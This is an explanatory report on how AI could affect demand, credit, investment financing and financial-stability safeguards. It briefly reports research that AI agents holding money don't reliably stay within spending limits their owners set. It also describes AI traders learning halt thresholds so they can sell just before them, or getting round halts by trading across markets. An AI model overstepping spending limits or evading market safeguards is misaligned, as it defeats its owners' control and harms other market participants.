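Citrini argues that a company can afford more AI even when its sales fall in a recession, if it cuts its spending on employees. Citrini's example is a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company's AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen.

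But the $30 million the company no longer pays in wages goes to others. AI suppliers receive $15 million and pay for chips, electricity, builders and their own staff. The other $15 million becomes profit for the owners or lower prices for customers. Suppose the workers would have spent $27 million of their lost wages, and those who receive the money instead spend $15 million of it. Total spending then falls by $12 million, less than half the $27 million cut in the workers' own spending.

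Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) takes this reply furthest. If AI produces much more, somebody earns income from selling the output, and prices can fall until people buy it. That income may be shared very unfairly without total spending collapsing. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, adds that Citrini stops the story too early, because cheap AI also makes legal advice, software and accounting cheaper, so people buy more of them or have money left for other things. He accepts that downward spirals happen but thinks other forces normally dampen a shock.

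These replies are weaker if the people who receive the income don't want to spend it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers a world in which income moves from workers who spend nearly everything to owners who already have most of what they want. Lower prices then wouldn't lead the owners to buy much more, and demand could collapse. The owners could invest their savings, but firms have little reason to expand if they expect few customers.

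The argument is still mostly theoretical. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, replied to Citrini that unemployment was only 4.28% and that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. This is a fair point about February 2026, but the scenario puts most of the layoffs later. The firm also trades the shares whose prices were at stake.

### Why firms might replace too many workers

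Even if total spending doesn't spiral, competition can push companies to automate more than is good for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also some of its customers. Each firm decides how many tasks to give to AI, and each additional task is harder to automate than the one before.

This example assumes ten equal firms that pay a wage of 100, and otherwise uses the paper's illustrative settings. AI does a worker's task for 30, so a firm saves 70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers 30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits and loses the other 70. The worker would have spent half of that, 35, on the industry's products. The lost sales are spread over all ten firms, so the firm that cut the job loses only 3.5.

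That firm keeps automating until adapting the next task to AI would cost 66.5, which is the saving of 70 minus its own lost sales of 3.5. If the ten firms decided together, they would subtract the full 35 in sales lost across all of them, and stop when adapting the next task would cost 35. Acting separately, they automate 1.9 times as many tasks, which leaves both workers and owners worse off. Every firm foresees this, but none would gain by automating less on its own.

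It is a trap but not a runaway, because in the basic model each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. A fall in sales caused by its rivals therefore gives a firm no reason to automate more, while Citrini's spiral depends on falling sales leading firms to do so. A company that can save money by replacing a worker with AI would want to do so in good times too. In practice, falling profits might force managers to make cuts they had been putting off, which would make this more likely, but they can make each cut only once.

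The basic model also assumes that wages never change and that owners spend none of their income in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms still automate too much without these assumptions. They conclude that a tax on automation would fix this, whereas a universal basic income would support people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change any firm's decision to automate.

### What interest rates and taxes can do

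The model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds a central bank. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners like accumulating wealth and save much more. AI lets firms automate more tasks, which raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43%. The economy could eventually produce 10% more with full employment, but whether it does depends on the central bank.

If output starts at 100, their illustrative settings lead to roughly these long-run results:

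| | Before AI | Real interest rate held fixed | Rate adjusted for full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

The same technology produces a slump in one case and a boom in the other. In the slump, workers bear the entire loss. Firms also invest less than in the boom because they expect weak sales, which lowers what the economy can produce later. Yet output settles at 93 even though the central bank does nothing about the fall in spending, so the loop's gain is below 1.

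Citrini objects that no interest rate can change the fact that an AI agent does a $180,000 job for $200 a month. That is true, but the central bank can support spending without saving that job. Cheaper loans encourage other firms to invest and owners to consume more, which creates work elsewhere, provided people can still do some work competitively. Fornaro and Wolf assume they can, and in their model people still do 57% of the tasks after the change.

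Monetary policy may still fall short. Once the first wave of AI investment ends, the interest rate needed for full employment could drop below zero. Central banks can't push rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. They can buy bonds with newly created reserves (quantitative easing), which puts deposits in the hands of the investors who sold the bonds. But if those investors don't want to spend, much of the money may stay in their accounts.

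Governments can support demand by giving money directly to people who will spend it, through employment subsidies or payments to households. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies paid for by a tax on owners, which make workers cheaper to hire and raise their incomes without adding to firms' costs. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, and they chose their numbers to show that the effect could be large enough to matter.

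### Stablecoins and payments between AI agents

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. In Citrini's scenario, AI shopping agents switch to stablecoins to avoid card fees of 2–3%. The switch would hurt banks that depend on those fees, but it wouldn't create any money.

A stablecoin issuer can't create tokens the way a bank creates deposits. Under the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, it must hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. When a customer pays $100 for 100 tokens, the issuer adds the $100 to its reserves. AI agents could pass one token around a thousand times a day and make $1,000 of payments with it, but there would still be only one dollar. Agents could add to credit only if somebody lent to them, and the lender would face the usual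 risk of not being repaid.

The danger with stablecoins is a run. Suppose an issuer has sold 100 tokens and its reserves have fallen to $98. If holders redeem 50 tokens at a dollar each, the other 50 are backed by $48, or 96 cents each. After 90 redemptions, the last ten are backed by only 80 cents each. Holders therefore want to redeem early, and an AI agent that checks the reserves every minute would have an advantage. Stanford University's *Experts explore AI’s financial impact beyond the soundbites* (2026) reports that Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve governor, compared the risks to those of money-market funds, which also promise a stable value.

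Something similar happened in March 2023, when Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, revealed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was stuck at Silicon Valley Bank. Even if Circle had lost the whole deposit, it would still have held about 92 cents in reserves for each token. The price nevertheless fell below 90 cents over the weekend, while banks were closed and Circle could not redeem tokens normally. It recovered once the American government promised to protect all the bank's depositors.

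In a larger run, issuers would have to sell government debt quickly and withdraw their bank deposits. That could disturb both markets, but most of the money would return to the banking system, because holders who redeem their tokens usually receive a bank deposit.

AI agents' payments are tiny for now. Chainalysis, an analysis firm, counted more than 138 million AI-triggered transactions through x402, a payment system from the American company Coinbase, according to the German cryptocurrency publication BTC-ECHO. Most were very small payments for computing power or access to AI models. Even at an average of one dollar each, they would total about $138 million, less than 1% of what Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw in a day. Research suggests that AI agents with access to money don't reliably stay within the spending limits their owners set.

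### Which versions need a policy failure

A stablecoin run can happen even if officials do everything right, but at current volumes it would do little harm to the wider economy. A collapse of the money stock would be disastrous. AI could cause the panic, but the money stock would collapse only if a central bank repeated the mistake of 1931 and did not replace lost reserves, which it can create at no cost.

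Regulators set capital rules and central banks set interest rates, so together they can stop almost any lending boom they recognise in time. But booms are hard to recognise because loans look safest when asset prices are rising, and AI credit models that learn from recent repayments would probably rate them as safe too. Officials could therefore act a year or two late without anyone behaving foolishly. Even so, lending could grow endlessly only if they kept ignoring the boom after it had become obvious.

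A slump in spending could begin without any obvious mistake. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the first phase of automation raises inflation. Keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead. A central bank would then see strong productivity, rising prices and a weak job market at the same time. If it kept interest rates high, as it normally does when inflation rises, it would put more people out of work.

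The slump would continue for many years only if governments also left taxes and benefits much as they are while income moved to people who spent little of it. In Citrini's scenario, politicians fail to act, arguing over payments to households and a tax on AI computing while federal revenue, which depends heavily on wages, falls 12% below forecast. But governments could tax profits instead or borrow more, and Citrini accepts that the United States would not default on debts in its own currency.

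## How lending and AI investment feed each other

Economists disagree about whether AI will one day reduce spending, but so far the effort to build it has added to spending. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, estimate that chip factories and data centres added an average of 0.4 percentage points to yearly American growth in the three years after AI investment took off in 2022. A growing part of the money comes from lenders, which creates a loop:

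1. Investors expect AI to earn large profits, so they pay more for AI companies' shares.
2. Companies with more valuable shares find it easier to borrow.
3. They spend the borrowed money on chips and data centres.
4. The extra computing power helps them build better models, which raise expected profits again.

This loop takes a long time to complete, because a data centre can take a year or more to build. But investors can react sooner. Spending on chips is revenue for chipmakers, so they report higher profits long before anyone has trained a better model. Investors may take those profits as proof that people want AI services, even though the final customers haven't paid for anything yet.

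The fourth step can also fail, because a better model raises its developer's expected profits only if competitors can't offer something similar for less. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a much lower cost. A week later Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Expected profits fell even though the technology had improved. The European Central Bank (ECB) still thinks cheaper models could undermine the value of AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

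### When earnings no longer cover the spending

Until recently, AI investment didn't depend much on lenders. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run enormous networks of data centres, paid for most of their AI investment out of earnings. In 2026 most of them invested more than their businesses brought in, according to ECB findings in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, and they sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market.

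Borrowing raises the loop gain by making companies more sensitive to investors' moods. A company that earns 100 and invests 100 can ignore a fall in its share price. If it invests 150, it needs outsiders to supply the other 50, and if they refuse, its investment falls by a third. Its suppliers then report lower sales, which gives investors another reason to sell.

The US Federal Reserve measured this borrowing in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the year's borrowing by non-financial companies with investment-grade ratings (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than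 6% in 2023. The Fed puts the total outstanding public debt at more than $1.1 trillion, excluding private loans.

Companies have also made promises that don't count as debt. Seven of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started. They also have at least $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses the service. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the same companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

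The $3 trillion is a maximum, since some of the guarantees may never cost anything. The Fed also adds up future payments at face value. At an interest rate of 5%, a promise to pay $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today, so the Fed warns against comparing the total directly with debt. Definitions also vary. Schroeder describes the $3 trillion as including the companies' debt, while Barr counts the debt separately. Realtid reports an ECB estimate of more than $4 trillion for off-balance-sheet commitments.

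*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, explains how a hyperscaler can get a data centre while keeping most of the debt off its own accounts. A separate company, in which the hyperscaler owns a minority stake, borrows the money and builds or buys the data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler is still committed to years of payments.

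### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Chipmakers and hyperscalers have invested more than $100 billion in AI laboratories and young cloud companies, which use the money to buy chips or rent computing power from their investors, according to a November speech by Barr reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. These investments are small for the investors but "critical" for the recipients.

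As an illustration, suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in a cloud company, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker 4 to make. The table compares this with an ordinary sale, ignoring tax:

| | Customer pays with its own money | Customer pays with the chipmaker's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the chipmaker reports | 10 | 10 |
| Profit it reports on the sale | 6 | 6 |
| Change in its cash | +6 | −4 |
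| Its shares in the customer | 0 | 10 |
| Extra loss if the customer fails | 0 | 10 |
| Overall result if the customer fails | +6 | −4 |

Revenue and profit look the same in both cases, but in the second the chipmaker has less cash than before and owns shares whose value depends on whether people buy the cloud company's services. If they do, the shares may be worth more than 10 and everyone gains, but if nobody wants the services, the chipmaker has in effect given away chips that cost it 4.

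Before that happens, the sale can raise the chipmaker's share price. If investors expected the profit of 6 every year and valued the chipmaker at 20 times its profit, the deal would add 120 to its market value, twelve times what the chipmaker invested. It could then raise money more cheaply and invest in more customers.

Debt makes the sums larger. Suppose the investment helps the cloud company borrow another 20, with the chips as security, so it spends 30 on chips that cost 12 to make. If the cloud company then fails and the chips resell for only 9, the lenders lose 11. The chipmaker loses its investment of 10 but made 18 on the sale, so it is still 8 ahead.

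The lenders might have refused the loan unless the chipmaker guaranteed that the chips would resell for at least 15. With that guarantee, the chipmaker owes the lenders 6 when the company fails, which leaves the chipmaker only 2 ahead and cuts the lenders' loss to 5. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that chipmakers give such guarantees.

A guarantee therefore moves losses from lenders to a company that is probably better able to bear them. According to Schroeder, the Fed makes the same point about circular financing in general. The largest companies could absorb the losses in a downturn and protect everyone else, but this means they could lose far more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

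### What worried investors and the ECB

The New York Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October 2026, and 20 of them (87%) named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. Contacts could name several risks, and the second most common was a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, named by 52%. Those who named AI had different dangers in mind, including cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits, so the 87% figure doesn't show how many expected a crash in AI shares.

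In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, Vice-President Boris Vujčić likewise writes that the value of AI companies depends on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports the ECB's concern that a wave of companies selling shares to the public for the first time could be a sign of late-stage enthusiasm. ECB staff expected such sales to raise about $212 billion in the United States in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025, according to Realtid. The ECB did not call AI a bubble.

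The ECB thinks banks could cope with a fall. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* reports that by June euro area banks had committed only €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, and that the borrowers had not yet used €11 billion of it. Pension funds and insurers could lose more. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) describes an ECB scenario from May in which disappointing AI revenue leads to losses on private loans. In it, pension funds lose 5–6% of their assets and insurers about 4%, while banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity.

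AI investment could hurt governments' finances even if every AI company repays its loans. In a speech covered by Realtid's *ECB varnar*, Vujčić said that AI companies may be competing with governments for investors' money, which could raise governments' borrowing costs. He expected large American technology companies to invest a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030. Higher government borrowing costs could also cause losses for the leveraged hedge funds that own government bonds.

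### The telecoms boom

The Fed compares the data-centre boom with the late 1990s, when telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Hyperscalers' investment and borrowing since 2020 have not yet overtaken the telecoms companies' from 1995 onwards, but Barr thinks they soon may.

That boom also involved a form of circular financing. Lucent, an American equipment maker, lent money to young telecoms companies so that they could buy its equipment. The loans helped Lucent report strong sales until some of those customers went bankrupt and could not repay. The companies were right about the technology, but internet traffic did not grow quickly enough to fill all the new cable, so it took longer to pay off than they had expected.

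Aldasoro and colleagues compared several past investment booms and found that when the booms ended, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. Growth slowed most after the American technology boom of the 1990s, although other booms had been bigger relative to the economy. Even so, the American recession of 2001 was short, and no major banking crisis followed.

Unused cable also stayed in the ground, where later internet companies could use it cheaply. AI chips lose their value much sooner. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that IT equipment makes up three-quarters of a data centre's cost and the building a quarter. According to the ECB, much of the borrowing will outlast the equipment it pays for. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that stay useful for five, it will still be repaying the loan for five years after the chips stop earning anything.

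However, today's biggest borrowers are very profitable, unlike many of the telecoms companies. In August 2026, John Williams, president of the New York Fed, gave this as a reason not to worry much about the borrowing, in an interview covered by The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). His argument applies less well to smaller companies. Barr said that financing costs had risen significantly in recent months for weaker firms that rely on outside money. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some companies had shelved planned bond sales, and that Moody's, a rating agency, doubted whether weaker borrowers could replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029.

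When lenders become more selective, they slow the loop between lending and AI investment, which is healthy if it happens gradually. If they all stop lending at once, companies that could eventually have repaid their loans may fail because they can't refinance them.

### If the boom ends

Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" because the boom still relies on limited debt. Much of the loss in a crash would therefore fall on shareholders. Those who bought AI shares with their savings would be poorer, but no lender would force them to sell. He worried more about fire sales by hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money.

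American banks have more at stake than European banks. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies involved in AI. This figure is the total amount at risk rather than an expected loss, and it includes loans to some of the most profitable companies in the world. Barr considers the banks' high capital a strong defence, but *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes him warning that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse because investors can't tell who holds the losses.

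The wider economy would suffer because companies would build fewer data centres and people who had lost money on shares would spend less. If American shareholders lost $10 trillion and cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion a year, or roughly 1% of the American economy, before counting the fall in investment. The central bank and the government could respond as they would to any other fall in spending.

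A bust would probably also slow AI development, since laboratories that depend on investors would have to train fewer or smaller models. This would give researchers more time to make AI safer and governments more time to write rules for it. But a laboratory short of cash might cut safety research or release a model early for the revenue. The slowdown might not last, because failed companies' chips would be sold cheaply, as fibre-optic cable was. The new owners might also be less careful than the old ones.

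### If the boom continues

Barr accepts that there may be no bust and that demand could be high enough to use everything companies are now building. This would be better for financial stability but could be worse for AI safety, because laboratories would develop more powerful models sooner and their financial commitments would make it expensive to stop.

A hypothetical AI laboratory earns 50 a year from its products. It pays 60 a year for computing power, half to run those products and half to develop its next model, and has 10 a year in other costs, so it loses 20 a year. It has 20 in cash. The next model needs six more months of work and should end the losses. If everything goes to plan, the laboratory will have 10 left when it launches the model.

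Then its researchers find a safety problem and want to stop development for six months. Under a take-or-pay contract, the laboratory must keep paying for computing power it isn't using. It loses 10 during the pause and another 10 while it finishes the model, so it has no money left at launch. If it could cancel the unused half of its computing power, it would earn 5 during the pause and still have 15 at launch.

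A laboratory could ask its investors for more money, and one that belongs to a company like Alphabet can rely on its parent's earnings. But with circular financing, an investor may also be the laboratory's supplier. If the laboratory cancels an order for chips, that investor loses the sale and its shares in the laboratory may fall in value, so it has two reasons to oppose a long pause. It also has a reason to support a short one, because a serious accident could destroy the value of its investment and bring stricter laws for the whole industry.

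Selling shares to the public may add to the pressure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was due to start trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Public shareholders can sell as soon as a launch is late, which would make it harder for the company to raise more money. Listing may also make a known safety problem harder to keep secret, because a listed company must tell investors about serious risks to its business.

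OpenAI's history offers some evidence that financial interests can limit a board's control over an AI laboratory. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within days, even though the board had the legal power to remove him. The board had not said it was acting on a safety concern, and employees had other reasons to support him, so this was not a clear case of investors overruling a safety decision.

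In 2025, investors asked directly for a change in how OpenAI was run. The Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October, but the non-profit kept the power to appoint the new company's board.

Evidence about the release of models is less direct. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Competition and financing are hard to separate because a laboratory that falls behind its rivals also finds it harder to raise money. A contract that made funding depend on a launch date would be much stronger evidence that financing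 affects releases, but companies rarely publish their funding terms.

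## What stops a financial spiral, and whether it works at machine speed

If the AI boom ended in forced selling, several safeguards would act as negative feedback on falling prices and bank withdrawals. A safeguard has to act before the spiral has done most of its damage, and the main ones work at very different speeds.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | How soon it acts | Loop it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
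| Trading halt | A price fall of a fixed size | Seconds | Sales that set off more sales |
| Capital and margin rules | Nothing; they apply all the time | Before the crisis | Forced selling by borrowers |
| Patient buyers | A price they consider too low | Seconds to months | Fire sales |
| Deposit insurance | The failure of a bank | Before the run, by reassuring depositors | Bank runs |
| Lender of last resort | A bank's request or an official decision | Hours or days | Bank runs and fire sales |

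Trading programs react within milliseconds. Customers can empty a bank in hours, or perhaps minutes if AI agents move their money. Officials usually need hours or days to agree on a response.

### Trading halts

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. A halt gives buyers time to find money and traders time to check for a faulty program. Even the five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for prices to steady. But a halt doesn't remove anyone's reason to sell, and a fund that owes its lender cash still owes it when trading resumes.

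Halts can also break the links between markets. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds that own baskets of shares. Some of the funds fell far below the value of their holdings because traders couldn't tell what the shares were worth.

European data cited by Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that trading halts make prices calmer once they begin. But an investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped. Her sale brings the halt closer, so the safeguard can itself create a positive feedback loop.

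China's experience in January 2016 fits this description. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index hit the 5% limit in the early afternoon and the 7% limit about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, the second about two minutes after the pause ended. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

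The rule doesn't explain the whole fall, because investors were also worried about weak manufacturing, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But a 2024 study by Chen and others, which Cecchetti and colleagues cite, describes the same pattern more generally: prices swing much more as they approach a limit, which makes a halt more likely. China's two limits were also unusually close together. American exchanges halted all share trading on four days in March 2020, and the index didn't reach the second limit on any of them.

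AI traders could learn where the limits are and sell just before prices reach them. Danielsson and Uthemann think these traders might also get around a halt by trading in several markets at once. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warns in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026) that halts may work less well where buyers and sellers deal with each other privately, and that AI could bring fast trading to those markets. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend halts that cover more markets and happen more often, probably with the help of AI, but note that a badly designed rule could drive trading abroad.

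### Capital, margins and patient buyers

Capital rules have a great advantage at machine speed because nobody has to react. The hypothetical fund with assets of 100 and a leverage limit of 10 started at its limit, so any loss forced it to sell. If it had started with leverage of 5, it could have lost about 11% of its assets before reaching the limit. Until then, its losses would not have forced it to sell, however fast others traded.

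Spare capital helps only if the firm can use it when it needs to. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut an extra capital requirement for banks from 1% to zero so that they could keep lending. Hedge funds generally face no such requirement. Their lenders limit their borrowing instead, and tend to raise margin requirements in a crisis.

Some rules try to prevent this. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect margin from both, can meet EU rules by charging 25% more than they need in calm times and letting the extra shrink when risk rises. If the necessary margin is 8, for example, a clearing house collects 10, and asks for more cash only if the necessary margin rises above 10.

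International rules also require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A bank could meet that standard and still be unprepared for a one-day run like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, which was exempt from the full rule. Cecchetti and colleagues want regulators to adjust liquidity requirements for faster runs and capital requirements for more frequent cyberattacks. They think the existing tools are probably enough once adjusted, unless AI changes finance much more than they expect.

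Patient buyers can limit a spiral without a regulator stepping in. In the fire-sale example with a gain of 0.45, suppose they bought enough to reverse 0.2 percentage points of every 1% fall. The gain would drop to 0.25, and a 1% shock would lead to a total fall of 1.3% instead of 1.8%. But these buyers need spare cash, and they have a reason to wait if they expect prices to fall further. In September 1998, Warren Buffett's company and two partners offered $250 million for Long-Term Capital Management, whose capital had been $4.7 billion at the start of the year. The bidders gave the fund about an hour to decide, and the deal fell through.

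AI could make these buyers much faster, though it is unclear whether they would still buy in a severe crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm markets on ordinary days but make the rare extreme falls worse.

### Deposit insurance and emergency loans

Deposit insurance stops most runs before they start, because insured customers have little to gain by withdrawing their money. The United States insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so customers with more than that in one bank still have a reason to run. An AI agent managing $2 million could divide it among eight banks so that all of it was insured. This would make runs less likely, but the owner would have little reason to care whether the banks were sound, and the insurer would bear more of the losses.

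The lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lends to banks that are sound but short of cash, and takes their bonds or loans as security. The journalist Walter Bagehot's classic advice, in *Lombard Street* (1873), was to lend freely, at a high interest rate, against good security. This lending is the most powerful safeguard because a central bank can create as much base money as it needs, but the money can still arrive too late.

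Suppose a bank has 10 units of cash and needs four hours to arrange a loan. If customers withdraw 2 units an hour, it has 2 left when the loan arrives. If AI agents withdraw 10 units an hour, it runs out of cash three hours before the loan arrives, even though the bank is equally sound in both cases.

Silicon Valley Bank had weak finances and too little time. After the first day of its run, its managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, far more than the bank was ready to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Regulators closed it that Friday, and the government announced protection for all its depositors on Sunday evening. Banks can get emergency loans faster without AI by doing the paperwork to pledge collateral in advance, so that the central bank has already checked it when they need to borrow.

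Many of the firms that might need help aren't banks. Cecchetti and colleagues point to a Bank of England facility, open since January 2025, that can lend to some of them. Insurers, pension schemes and the type of fund that nearly failed in 2022 can borrow against gilts, but only after the Bank has decided that the gilt market is in serious trouble.

### Why payments can't stop for long

When a stock market closes, investors still own their shares. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, at the start of the First World War, and for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even a short closure can do harm. Hong Kong closed its stock market for the rest of the week after the crash of 19 October 1987. Prices fell by a third on the day it reopened, and the company that guaranteed trades in share futures needed a rescue.

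A missed payment does harm on the day it is due. A shop that can't receive its customers' money can't pay its suppliers, who then can't pay their staff. Stopping all payments to end a bank run would therefore start another loop. When Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015, it limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day but let people keep paying by card within the country.

For payments, the alternative to a halt is quick repair. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022, and whether important firms need completely separate backup systems. In August, Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called for financial firms to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", or empty computers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising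 from frontier AI models* (2026). Hurried repairs carry risks too. In July 2024, a faulty security update from CrowdStrike caused computer failures worldwide. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) puts the losses at about $5.4 billion.

### Lending without waiting for officials

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks promise to lend automatically when a crisis meets certain conditions. The money would arrive sooner, and the promise might also change what AI traders do beforehand. Suppose a trading strategy makes money only if prices fall by more than 10%. If everyone knows that the central bank will stop any fall at 8%, an AI trader has no reason to use it. In their model, such a promise can rule out a run that happens only because all investors expect the others to run.

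The main objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Danielsson and Uthemann don't discuss it. If lenders fear that prices could fall by 20% and therefore ask for a 20% margin, a fund with capital of 10 can own assets of 50. If the central bank promises to stop any fall at 8%, lenders can safely accept an 8% margin, and the same fund can own assets of 125. If the promise fails and prices drop by 20%, the loss is 25 instead of 10, and the lenders bear the 15 that the fund's capital doesn't cover.

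Capital rules could limit this extra borrowing, and Bagehot's high interest rate would make rescue less attractive. Central banks also avoid saying exactly when they will help, so that nobody can count on it. This vagueness may do more harm with AI traders. Danielsson and Uthemann note that an AI system can't learn from data on past crises how officials will behave in the next one, so it may not wait for help. Yet officials create expectations even without a promise. The Standard's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* reports that the US Treasury stepped in to cap long-term bond yields in August 2026. Investors may now expect it to do so again.

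Traders could also exploit a fixed trigger. A fund that knows when support will arrive could sell until it does, then buy back before prices recover. And the lending program would have to decide within minutes whether a bank is bankrupt or only short of cash, which officials sometimes get wrong even when they have a weekend to work on it.

### Official systems that make the same mistakes

Danielsson and Uthemann also want central banks to have AI systems linked directly to those of private firms. The central bank's system could query each firm's system for how much it would sell if the central bank lent at a certain rate. It would add up the responses, send the total to every system and repeat the query until the responses stopped changing. The Bank of England has already run a slower exercise of this kind with people at financial firms. AI could complete many more rounds, perhaps while a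 crisis was under way.

A firm that wants cheap loans could exaggerate in its answers how much it would sell without them. Telling every system the same total could even do harm, since shared information can make it easier for all of them to pull out at once.

Shared mistakes are harder to avoid. If a private system and an official system each miss one danger in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one danger in a hundred. If they rely on the same model and data, both may miss the same one in ten. Danielsson and Uthemann think authorities are unlikely to build their own systems and will probably partner with private companies. In a later policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues say supervisors should ideally develop their own, because commercial tools could leave supervisors relying on the industry's assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before the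 2007–09 crisis.

Even a separate official system would have few past crises to learn from, and each was different. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that AI is least reliable when the decisions matter most. The case for using official AI to rehearse crises and spot trouble is therefore stronger than the case for letting it decide on its own who gets a loan.

### What is in force

Automatic crisis lending and links between official and private AI are still academic proposals, and the recommendations by Cecchetti and colleagues are advice to regulators. Breeden raised two questions for study: whether AI trading needs something like a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty models cause a collapse, and whether trading agents could have public goals built into their instructions. The Bank of England is working on simulations of AI traders with the German central bank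 and the BIS.

EU law already requires firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. That could stop a single faulty program like Knight Capital's. A switch to stop AI trading across the whole market would be harder to design, because someone would have to identify which orders came from AI, and blocking them would remove AI buyers as well as AI sellers. It could also interrupt firms halfway through a trade. For example, a fund that had bought shares but not yet sold futures to hedge them would be exposed to a fall in prices.

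The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions but can't pass laws. In August, Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026), he called cyberattacks the most immediate AI danger and asked governments to support the safe release of new models. He also warned that borrowing in share markets could make a fall in prices worse.

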